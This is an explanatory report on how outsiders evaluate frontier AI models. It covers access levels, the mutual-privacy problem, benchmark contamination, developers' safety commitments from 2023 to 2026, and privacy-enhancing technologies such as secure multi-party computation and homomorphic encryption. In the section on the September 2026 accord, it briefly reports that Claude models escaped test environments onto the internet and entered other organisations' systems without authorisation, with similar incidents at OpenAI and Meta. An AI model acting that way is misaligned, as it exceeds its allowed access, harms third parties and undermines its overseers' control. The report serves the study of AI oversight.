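# Checking frontier AI models from outside with privacy-enhancing technologies, and what this means for developers' safety commitments

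## What does checking an AI model from outside involve, and what does each side need to keep secret?

In an external evaluation of an AI model, people who do not work for the company that built it test what the model can do, how it behaves, and whether the company's safety claims are correct. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies at the frontier, sell access to their best models over the internet but keep the models on their own servers. Anyone can test the public product as a customer, but outsiders need the company's consent to test a model before its release or to look inside it.

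An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it, or retrain it until its safeguards are gone. When someone sends the model a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, which stay the same for every question. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for each input, so they are a record of what the model computed on the way to a particular answer. Developers also guard the architecture, which is the plan for how the layers fit together, and the inference code, which is the software that runs the trained model.

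### One ordinary test

SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, shows how a typical evaluation works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the evaluator sends the model a prompt (the input text) containing a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model returns a change to the code. The evaluator's software applies the change and runs two sets of checks that the model has not seen. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass, and the second set passed before and must still pass. The model solves the problem only if every check succeeds. Its score is the share of problems it solves, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

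Safety tests follow the same routine with different prompts. An evaluator might ask for help with a cyberattack, or set up a scenario in which the model would benefit from lying, and then have experts or another model grade the responses. Developers use the results to decide on safeguards, and sometimes to postpone a release. But a good score is limited evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

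### How much the tester can see

Evaluators sort access into three levels, using terms from software testing. The table follows the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and the list of risks in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer risks |
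|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Little more than with a customer, unless the evaluator gets a version without safety training |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as certain activations or the probability of each possible next word | Outsiders can work out the model's size and parts of its architecture |
| White-box | Examine weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would shift if the numbers changed), and retrain the model | Theft or reconstruction of the model |

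Researchers have worked out the width of a commercial model's layers from the seemingly harmless probabilities in the grey-box row. Evaluators want these probabilities because a tester can read off how likely the right answer is instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. The two papers disagree about how to classify an arrangement in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues treat it as a safer way to give white-box access, while the 2024 paper classes it as very light grey-box access.

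Most outside evaluators get black-box access for only a short time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra but got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

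### Who does the checking

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test frontier models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Nonprofits do much of the remaining work, and university researchers also take part. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best-known nonprofits, tests models, as do Transluce and SecureBio. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how to audit the companies themselves. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

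An evaluator measures something about a model, while an auditor goes further and checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, usually with information the company does not publish. Both have mostly relied on voluntary agreements for access, so a company can decline an evaluator's terms.

### What each side protects

Developers have several reasons for secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a thief could take all of that value by copying a file. Improvements to architecture and training are worth nearly as much to a rival, since they halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Training data can contain users' personal information or expose the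 company to copyright claims. A leaked description of the safeguards would help people get around them.

Evaluators protect their prompts for several reasons. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a government may keep such material secret on national-security grounds. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that a private auditor could treat its prompts as intellectual property and build a business on them. Evaluators may also need to keep their methods secret so that developers cannot game the tests. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and switched the pollution controls accordingly. An AI developer would not need to detect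 a test this way, because it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout.

The most common worry is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A model trained on the questions can pass from memory. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in 31 models, using two well-known sets of maths problems. They had a chatbot reword the problems, then compared how well each model continued the original and reworded text. A model that does far better on the original wording was probably trained on it. Qwen-1.8B, a small Chinese model, correctly continued every sampled passage in 25 problems from the test portion of one set. Aquila2-34B was accidentally trained on the entire test portion of the other set.

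*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, which slightly overstates the finding. The "half" refers to problems that the benchmarks' makers set aside for training, which developers may legitimately use, though they ought to say so. For the test problems, Xu and colleagues report individual cases but no overall rate.

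*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a leaked test raises a model's score. The researchers trained dozens of small models, each on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with ten copies or fewer and jumped to the ceiling at about 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, so the models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics.

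The largest of these models had 344 million weights, tiny by current standards, and could solve almost none of the problems without a leak. The experiment therefore isolates memorisation well, but it cannot show how a leak affects a model that already solves half the test. The copy counts will not carry over to frontier models either, because adding fresh training text diluted the effect.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) covers a more realistic case, a capable model with 7 billion weights given some further training. After training on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%, so fewer than 4,000 leaked examples produced more than half the improvement that the much larger clean set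 did.

Frontier models have the problem too. For the same article on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had one model question three leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI has since re-examined that benchmark as well.

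All of these cases involve public questions, which anyone collecting training text from the web could pick up. None of the studies documents a developer training on prompts that an evaluator sent it in confidence. Evaluators who keep their tests secret are guarding against training that would be hard to prove afterwards. For instance, the method of Xu and colleagues can miss a model that trained on reworded questions.

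### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Pₘ is the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and Rₑ is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If these two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, Pₑ is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and Rₘ is what the owner needs from the evaluator. If Pₘ overlaps with Rₑ and Pₑ overlaps with Rₘ, the problem is mutual, and no arrangement that protects only one party will solve it.

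Evaluators need access to weights, activations, architecture and training data, all of which developers want to keep secret. Evaluators, in turn, want to keep their test questions secret. A developer doesn't directly need to read the questions, but it does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling sensitive access securely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluation, which reveals the questions.

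The paper's main criticism is that almost all the work has gone into protecting the developer's secrets. Of the technical proposals at the time, one would have the model's owner read and approve all the audit code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about hidden data, but give the owner a full view of the audit. Further proposals protect the weights by keeping them on the developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send its prompts there. The paper cites one partial exception, a 2024 trial with a secure enclave (a hardware-protected part of a computer), which gave the evaluator more protection but revealed the model's architecture.

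Some people argue that evaluators should work in the open, so that others can judge the quality of their tests. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a body could accredit evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. I find that reply only half convincing. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model often failed, and 59.4% had serious faults, such as checks that rejected correct solutions. The engineers could find those faults because they could read the problems. A secret test may contain just as many, and fewer people could notice them.

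The other objection is that developers know their own models best and could help evaluators test them better if they saw the evaluators' methods. Anthropic made this point after an early audit by the group that became METR. The authors agree, but would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even though evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew.

### Why the usual arrangements leave someone exposed

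Most evaluators access a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts to the developer's servers. The model's weights stay on those servers, but the developer can read the prompts.

The usual remedy is a contract, such as a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to store the prompts. The nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles requires one from every company whose models it tests, but it cannot check whether companies keep the promise, and ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". The nonprofit therefore calls the puzzles it sends to companies "semi-private" and keeps a separate set that it never sends through a commercial API; *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives 120 puzzles in each set for the second version of the test. It also releases a new version roughly every year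 and watches whether scores on the semi-private puzzles drift towards scores on the public ones.

A developer can also stop offering zero retention. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts to its most capable models for at least 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that ARC Prize Foundation then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, because doing so would have handed over the questions. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after launch, after complaints from business customers, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. The rule was meant to help catch misuse, the same need for assurance that Bucknall and colleagues describe, but it left the public without a verified test result.

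An evaluator could avoid all this by running the model on its own machines, as anyone can when the weights are public. With a proprietary model, this moves the whole risk to the developer, which would have to trust an outside organisation to secure its most valuable asset. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of frontier weights so that its benchmark could stay secret. Their paper comes from Google, the nonprofit OpenMined and several partners, who have a stake in the alternative they built, but I have seen no counterexample.

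The two sides could instead hand everything to a neutral third party that runs the test and reports the score. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, since developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the third party.

To replace an intermediary who can see both sides' secrets, a privacy-enhancing technology would have to run the developer's weights on the evaluator's prompts while hiding the weights from the evaluator and the prompts from the developer. It would also have to prove to both sides that only the agreed test ran and that only the agreed result left the machine.

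## What have AI developers promised about outside checks?

Developers' existing promises are the starting point for deciding how far they would have to cooperate with outside checks that use privacy-enhancing technologies. A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will manage the risks of its models, and is not enforceable in itself. Since 2023 the leading developers have signed four sets of promises that mention outside testers or auditors. Most have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary but sets out how companies can meet duties that European law imposes whether or not they sign.

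| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, safety chapter (by August 2025) | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
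| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Joined later | No | Yes | No |

### The White House commitments, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The first promise was to test models through internal and external red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave or do harm. The tests were to cover misuse, risks to society and national-security dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and companies were to draw on independent experts for major releases. The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and to publish a report on the safety evaluations of each significant new model.

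The promise did not specify how much access the independent experts should have, how long they should get, who should choose them or whether they could publish their findings, so a company could keep it by paying a few specialists to test a chatbot for an afternoon.

It was more specific about secrecy. Companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal them.

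### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four others, including Nvidia, signed later. The signatories were unusually international, with firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

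Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define when a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below that threshold. If nothing could keep the risk below it, the company would not develop or deploy the model. When assessing risks, companies were to consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate".

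Two later clauses deal with outsiders. Under the seventh, companies should be open about how they carry out the other promises, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give fuller details to trusted actors, such as their home governments. Under the eighth, they should explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

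"If at all" weakens the eighth clause considerably, because a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The seventh clause lets each company decide when its own exception applies. A rival or a member of the public who thinks a company has withheld too much has nobody to appeal to. The text also has no rules on what a trusted actor may do with the details it receives.

### The EU Code of Practice, July 2025

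The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only models that pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way, and from August 2026 the Commission can fine them if they fail to.

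The Code goes much further on outside checks than the texts before it. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A signatory can skip the outside tests only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

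The Code also describes what an evaluation team needs, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. This covers much of white-box access. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, companies must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model. They may provide it through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, and they must not retaliate legally against evaluators who follow the rules.

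### The 2026 round

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By its own terms, the final order cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence. Thirty calendar days contain about as many working days as the EU Code suggests, but the order makes them the maximum. Public scrutiny is also limited because Washington is keeping its rulebook for frontier models private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* after the White House met developers in August.

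Twenty-two political leaders called on 21 September for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The call was addressed to companies but did not bind them.

Eight days later, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord followed a series of accidents during testing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered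 other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack into systems.
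2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Under the third layer, an auditor could assess whether monitoring works by reading logs, interviewing staff and staging a fake incident, without testing what the model knows about pathogens. The layer does not require the company to give the auditor weights, activations or any set amount of time. The company chooses the auditor, and under the fourth layer the findings go to its board, with no duty to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing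 method. The companies instead agreed to meet regularly and develop standards together.

The accord's wording leaves its force unclear. It says companies "should" adopt the four layers and has no legal weight, as Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, but its closing lines say that each company is committed to them. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He was less hopeful about outsiders, saying "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

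Still, the accord marked a change for the Trump administration. Eastland says officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the list of signatories published by the Canadian prime minister's office: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society groups also signed, including SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management. Global News'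 *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan, which took part in the meeting but is not on the Canadian list. Britain also took part. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports an offer of expertise from its AI Security Institute but does not mention a signature.

Under the Call, developers promise to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, to tell the public about known risks, and to set up ways of shutting systems down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on the French presidency's account, says that signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. That could be the most useful promise of the 2026 round for outsiders, who now have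 to compare reports that each company writes in its own way. It has the same problem as the Seoul commitments, though, because somebody has to decide which results are sensitive. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the testing promise more cautiously, as permission for "some" independent testing, and says that nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce it.

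On 3 December the six accord companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Standard.

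The companies may hire their auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and those standards will be internal ones that the companies write themselves. The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor was to assess the company's controls, but under the December statement it is to "monitor model safety". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some American states have begun to write audits into law, which may eventually set deadlines.

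### Guarding the weights and letting people in

The 2023 commitments call for both tight control of model weights and the use of outside experts, but they are vague about what access those experts should get. A company can therefore meet both by letting the experts type questions into its product. The two goals conflict when a text calls for deeper access, and of the five texts, only the EU Code does.

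The Code says evaluators may need activations and gradients. It also tells signatories to limit how many people and programs can reach unreleased weights, review all software that touches them, and harden the interfaces to them with measures such as output rate limits. Studying activations requires a lot of output from interfaces of this kind. The Code deals with this overlap by requiring evaluators to have their own information-security procedures and to agree to protect confidential business information. Companies are to consider the security risks of the access they give and take suitable precautions.

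The company initially decides how much access remains after those precautions. A cautious security team could conclude in good faith that gradients are too dangerous to share and that an API is appropriate. An evaluator could reply, also in good faith, that testing through an API reveals little about hidden behaviour. The Code gives no method for settling the disagreement, although the Commission can judge the matter when it enforces the Act.

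The Code also includes protections for evaluators' secrets. Signatories that give independent evaluators access after release must not train their models on the inputs or outputs of the tests without permission, and may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Code is the only one of the five texts that directly addresses the contamination problem. But evaluators cannot check whether signatories keep this promise, just as they cannot check whether a developer honours a zero-retention contract.

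None of the five texts calls for developers to use privacy-enhancing technologies for outside checks. The 2023 and Seoul commitments, the accord's four layers and the published accounts of the Paris Call do not mention them. The EU Code comes closest, in an appendix on theft. Its measures for protecting unreleased weights while a model is running include confidential computing in hardware-based trusted execution environments (secure enclaves), with attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the software running on it. The Code therefore already recommends, where appropriate, much of the equipment that a mutually private evaluation would need, but only to protect the weights from thieves and disloyal employees. It does not connect this equipment with the evaluators that companies are asked to admit.

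### How well companies kept their earlier promises

Pledges like the Paris Call have a mixed record when no regulator follows them up. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was more pessimistic. He told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that without regulators "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the building blocks of an existing safety system, on the grounds that frontier developers have adopted them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the public disclosures of 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Scores were lowest on the promise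 to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. The study could score only what companies made public, so a company with excellent security that it doesn't disclose gets the same zero as one with no security. Security teams have sound reasons not to disclose their measures. The result is therefore little evidence about security itself, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to confirm a promise from published documents, particularly a promise about secrecy.

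At a summit in November 2023, AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. They kept that promise late and for only some of their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, under the voluntary arrangements described in Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

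The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, praised Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI for new commitments in the run-up to the February 2025 deadline, and asked where Mistral's was. By March 2025 the evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published policies, out of 20 signatories. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria, many of them taken from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria were demanding, and companies had never promised to meet them. The scores also rate only the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its own document.

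The clearest dispute over whether a developer broke its promises concerns Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release, and critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its public commitments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

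Both sides can defend their positions from the text of the Seoul commitments. Anyone could use the model from March, so the parliamentarians had good reason to count that as deployment and to expect the safety information then. But the commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model, do not define deployment, and ask only for an explanation of how outsiders took part. Google named one tester but did not say when the tester had the model, for how long or what it found. A breach is hard to prove from the wording alone, though Google did less than a reader in 2024 would have expected. OpenAI used a similar gap that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said that the model was not at the frontier.

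The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a consistent schedule, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. The six accord companies have had a date for hiring an auditor since the December meeting, but a company could decline all three requests and still comply with the accord's four layers.

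## Which technologies can compute on secrets without revealing them, and at what cost?

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people compute on data, or check facts about it, while limiting what each of them learns. In theory, several of these technologies can run any program, including an AI model, on inputs that nobody involved can read. In practice, running a language model this way takes from a few per cent longer than usual to tens of thousands of times longer, depending on the method. The slowest methods generally require the least trust in hardware.

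### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call the goal of these tools "structured transparency" (*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, 2020). A system has structured transparency if it enforces a decision, made in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. For example, a secret ballot lets the public learn the count without learning how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can signal that a bag is safe without anyone seeing the contents.

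Information is hard to control because anyone who receives a copy can do as they like with it. Sharing one fact also often means revealing others. A barman checking that a customer is old enough to drink has to see the whole driving licence, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. People usually deal with both problems by appointing a trusted overseer, who then knows more than anyone else and needs overseeing too. The neutral third party that Bucknall and colleagues considered for AI tests has this drawback. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds that whoever holds the information can edit it before passing it on. For example, a developer could change a model after an auditor had approved it.

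The 2020 paper breaks structured transparency into five requirements and explains them using the example of a letter. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a test in which both sides have secrets.

| Requirement | In a letter | In a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The developer cannot read the prompts, and the evaluator cannot read the weights |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive matters out of the text | Nobody can work back from the score to a prompt or to the weights |
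| Input verification | The signature | The evaluator can confirm which version of the model took the test |
| Output verification | An unbroken wax seal | Both sides can confirm that the agreed test code ran unaltered |
| Flow governance | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | Nobody can change the test, or run another, without the consent of those with a stake in it |

Privacy and verification conflict because the easiest way to check a test is to look at everything in it. In 2020, Trask and colleagues did not expect any single technology to meet every requirement. They also warned that the tools enforce whatever agreement people build into them, so running a badly designed test in secret does not fix its design.

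### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation divides a calculation among two or more parties so that none of them sees the secret numbers. The parties split each number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and each party works only on its own shares.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the products, so a single multiplication shows most of the method. Suppose the developer has a weight of 7 and the evaluator's prompt supplies an input of 5. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The developer picks 60 at random, keeps it, and sends the evaluator 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves 7. The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from 48, because the developer's random number could be any whole number from 0 to 100, and each would give a different weight. The evaluator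 splits 5 in the same way, sending 33 to the developer and keeping 73.

To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, because the product contains terms such as 60 × 73 that combine one share from each party. The parties therefore prepare helper values in advance: two random numbers, here *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, and their product, *c* = 12. Each party holds shares of all three without knowing the values.

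| | Value | Developer's share | Evaluator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 60 | 48 |
| Input | 5 | 33 | 73 |
| *a* | 3 | 90 | 14 |
| *b* | 4 | 22 | 83 |
| *c* | 12 | 71 | 42 |

The multiplication then has four steps:

1. Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight and announces the result. The developer announces 71 (60 − 90 = −30, which is 71 modulo 101) and the evaluator announces 34. Together they make *d* = 7 − 3 = 4.
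2. They do the same with the input and *b*. The developer announces 11 and the evaluator 91, which make *e* = 5 − 4 = 1.
3. Each party computes its share of *c*, plus *d* times its share of *b*, plus *e* times its share of *a*. The developer also adds *de* = 4. The developer gets 51 and the evaluator gets 85.
4. 51 + 85 = 136, which leaves 35, the product of 7 and 5.

The method works because the weight equals *a* + *d* and the input equals *b* + *e*, so their product is *ab* + *db* + *ea* + *de*, or 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35. In a real run, the parties would skip the fourth step and use their shares, 51 and 85, in the next calculation, combining shares only for the final answer.

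The only numbers both sides see are 4 and 1 and the pieces that make them up. The evaluator cannot work out the weight from *d* without knowing *a*. The developer, who knows the weight, can work out *a*, but that doesn't help it find the input, which *b* hides. Each set of helper values can be used only once, because if the same *a* hid two weights, the difference between the two announced numbers would equal the difference between the weights.

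The parties need either a trusted dealer to hand out the helper values or a slower protocol for making them. They must also trust one another to follow the rules, unless they use a stronger version that catches cheating but adds overhead. If there are several servers, the developer must trust them not to pool their shares, because enough of them together could reconstruct the weights. But every necessary shareholder has a veto, since nobody can finish the calculation alone, which makes the method the clearest technical example of flow governance.

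Some details leak even when every party follows the protocol. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a two-server system whose security proof allows the servers to learn the shapes of the data passing through the model, which would reveal something about its architecture to an evaluator. The system ran BERT-large, a small language model from 2018, in about a quarter less time than the previous best system of its kind.

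Most work in this field stops at models about the size of BERT, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check hosted AI models. The survey credits the PUMA system with the first run on a model with 7 billion weights. PUMA split the work among three parties and needed about five minutes per token, the word fragment that a language model reads or writes.

### Homomorphic encryption

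With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts the prompt and sends it to the developer, whose server runs the model on the encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them. The evaluator then decrypts the result. The parties do not have to exchange messages at every multiplication.

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on a number they cannot read, as in this toy version, which is much too small to be secure. The evaluator chooses a secret key, 1,009. To encrypt a digit, the evaluator adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,009, so 2 might become 2 + 30 + 37 × 1,009 = 37,365. To decrypt, the evaluator divides by 1,009, takes the remainder (32) and reads its last digit (2). If the developer's weight is 3, the developer multiplies 37,365 by 3 and returns 112,095. When the evaluator decrypts this, the remainder is 96 and its last digit is 6, which is 2 × 3. The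 developer has multiplied the two numbers without seeing the 2 or the 6.

The evaluator could recover the weight here by dividing 112,095 by 37,365. Real systems mix many weights into each result, but they still need extra measures to keep the weights secret from the person with the key. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) protects the prompt but treats the weights and architecture as public.

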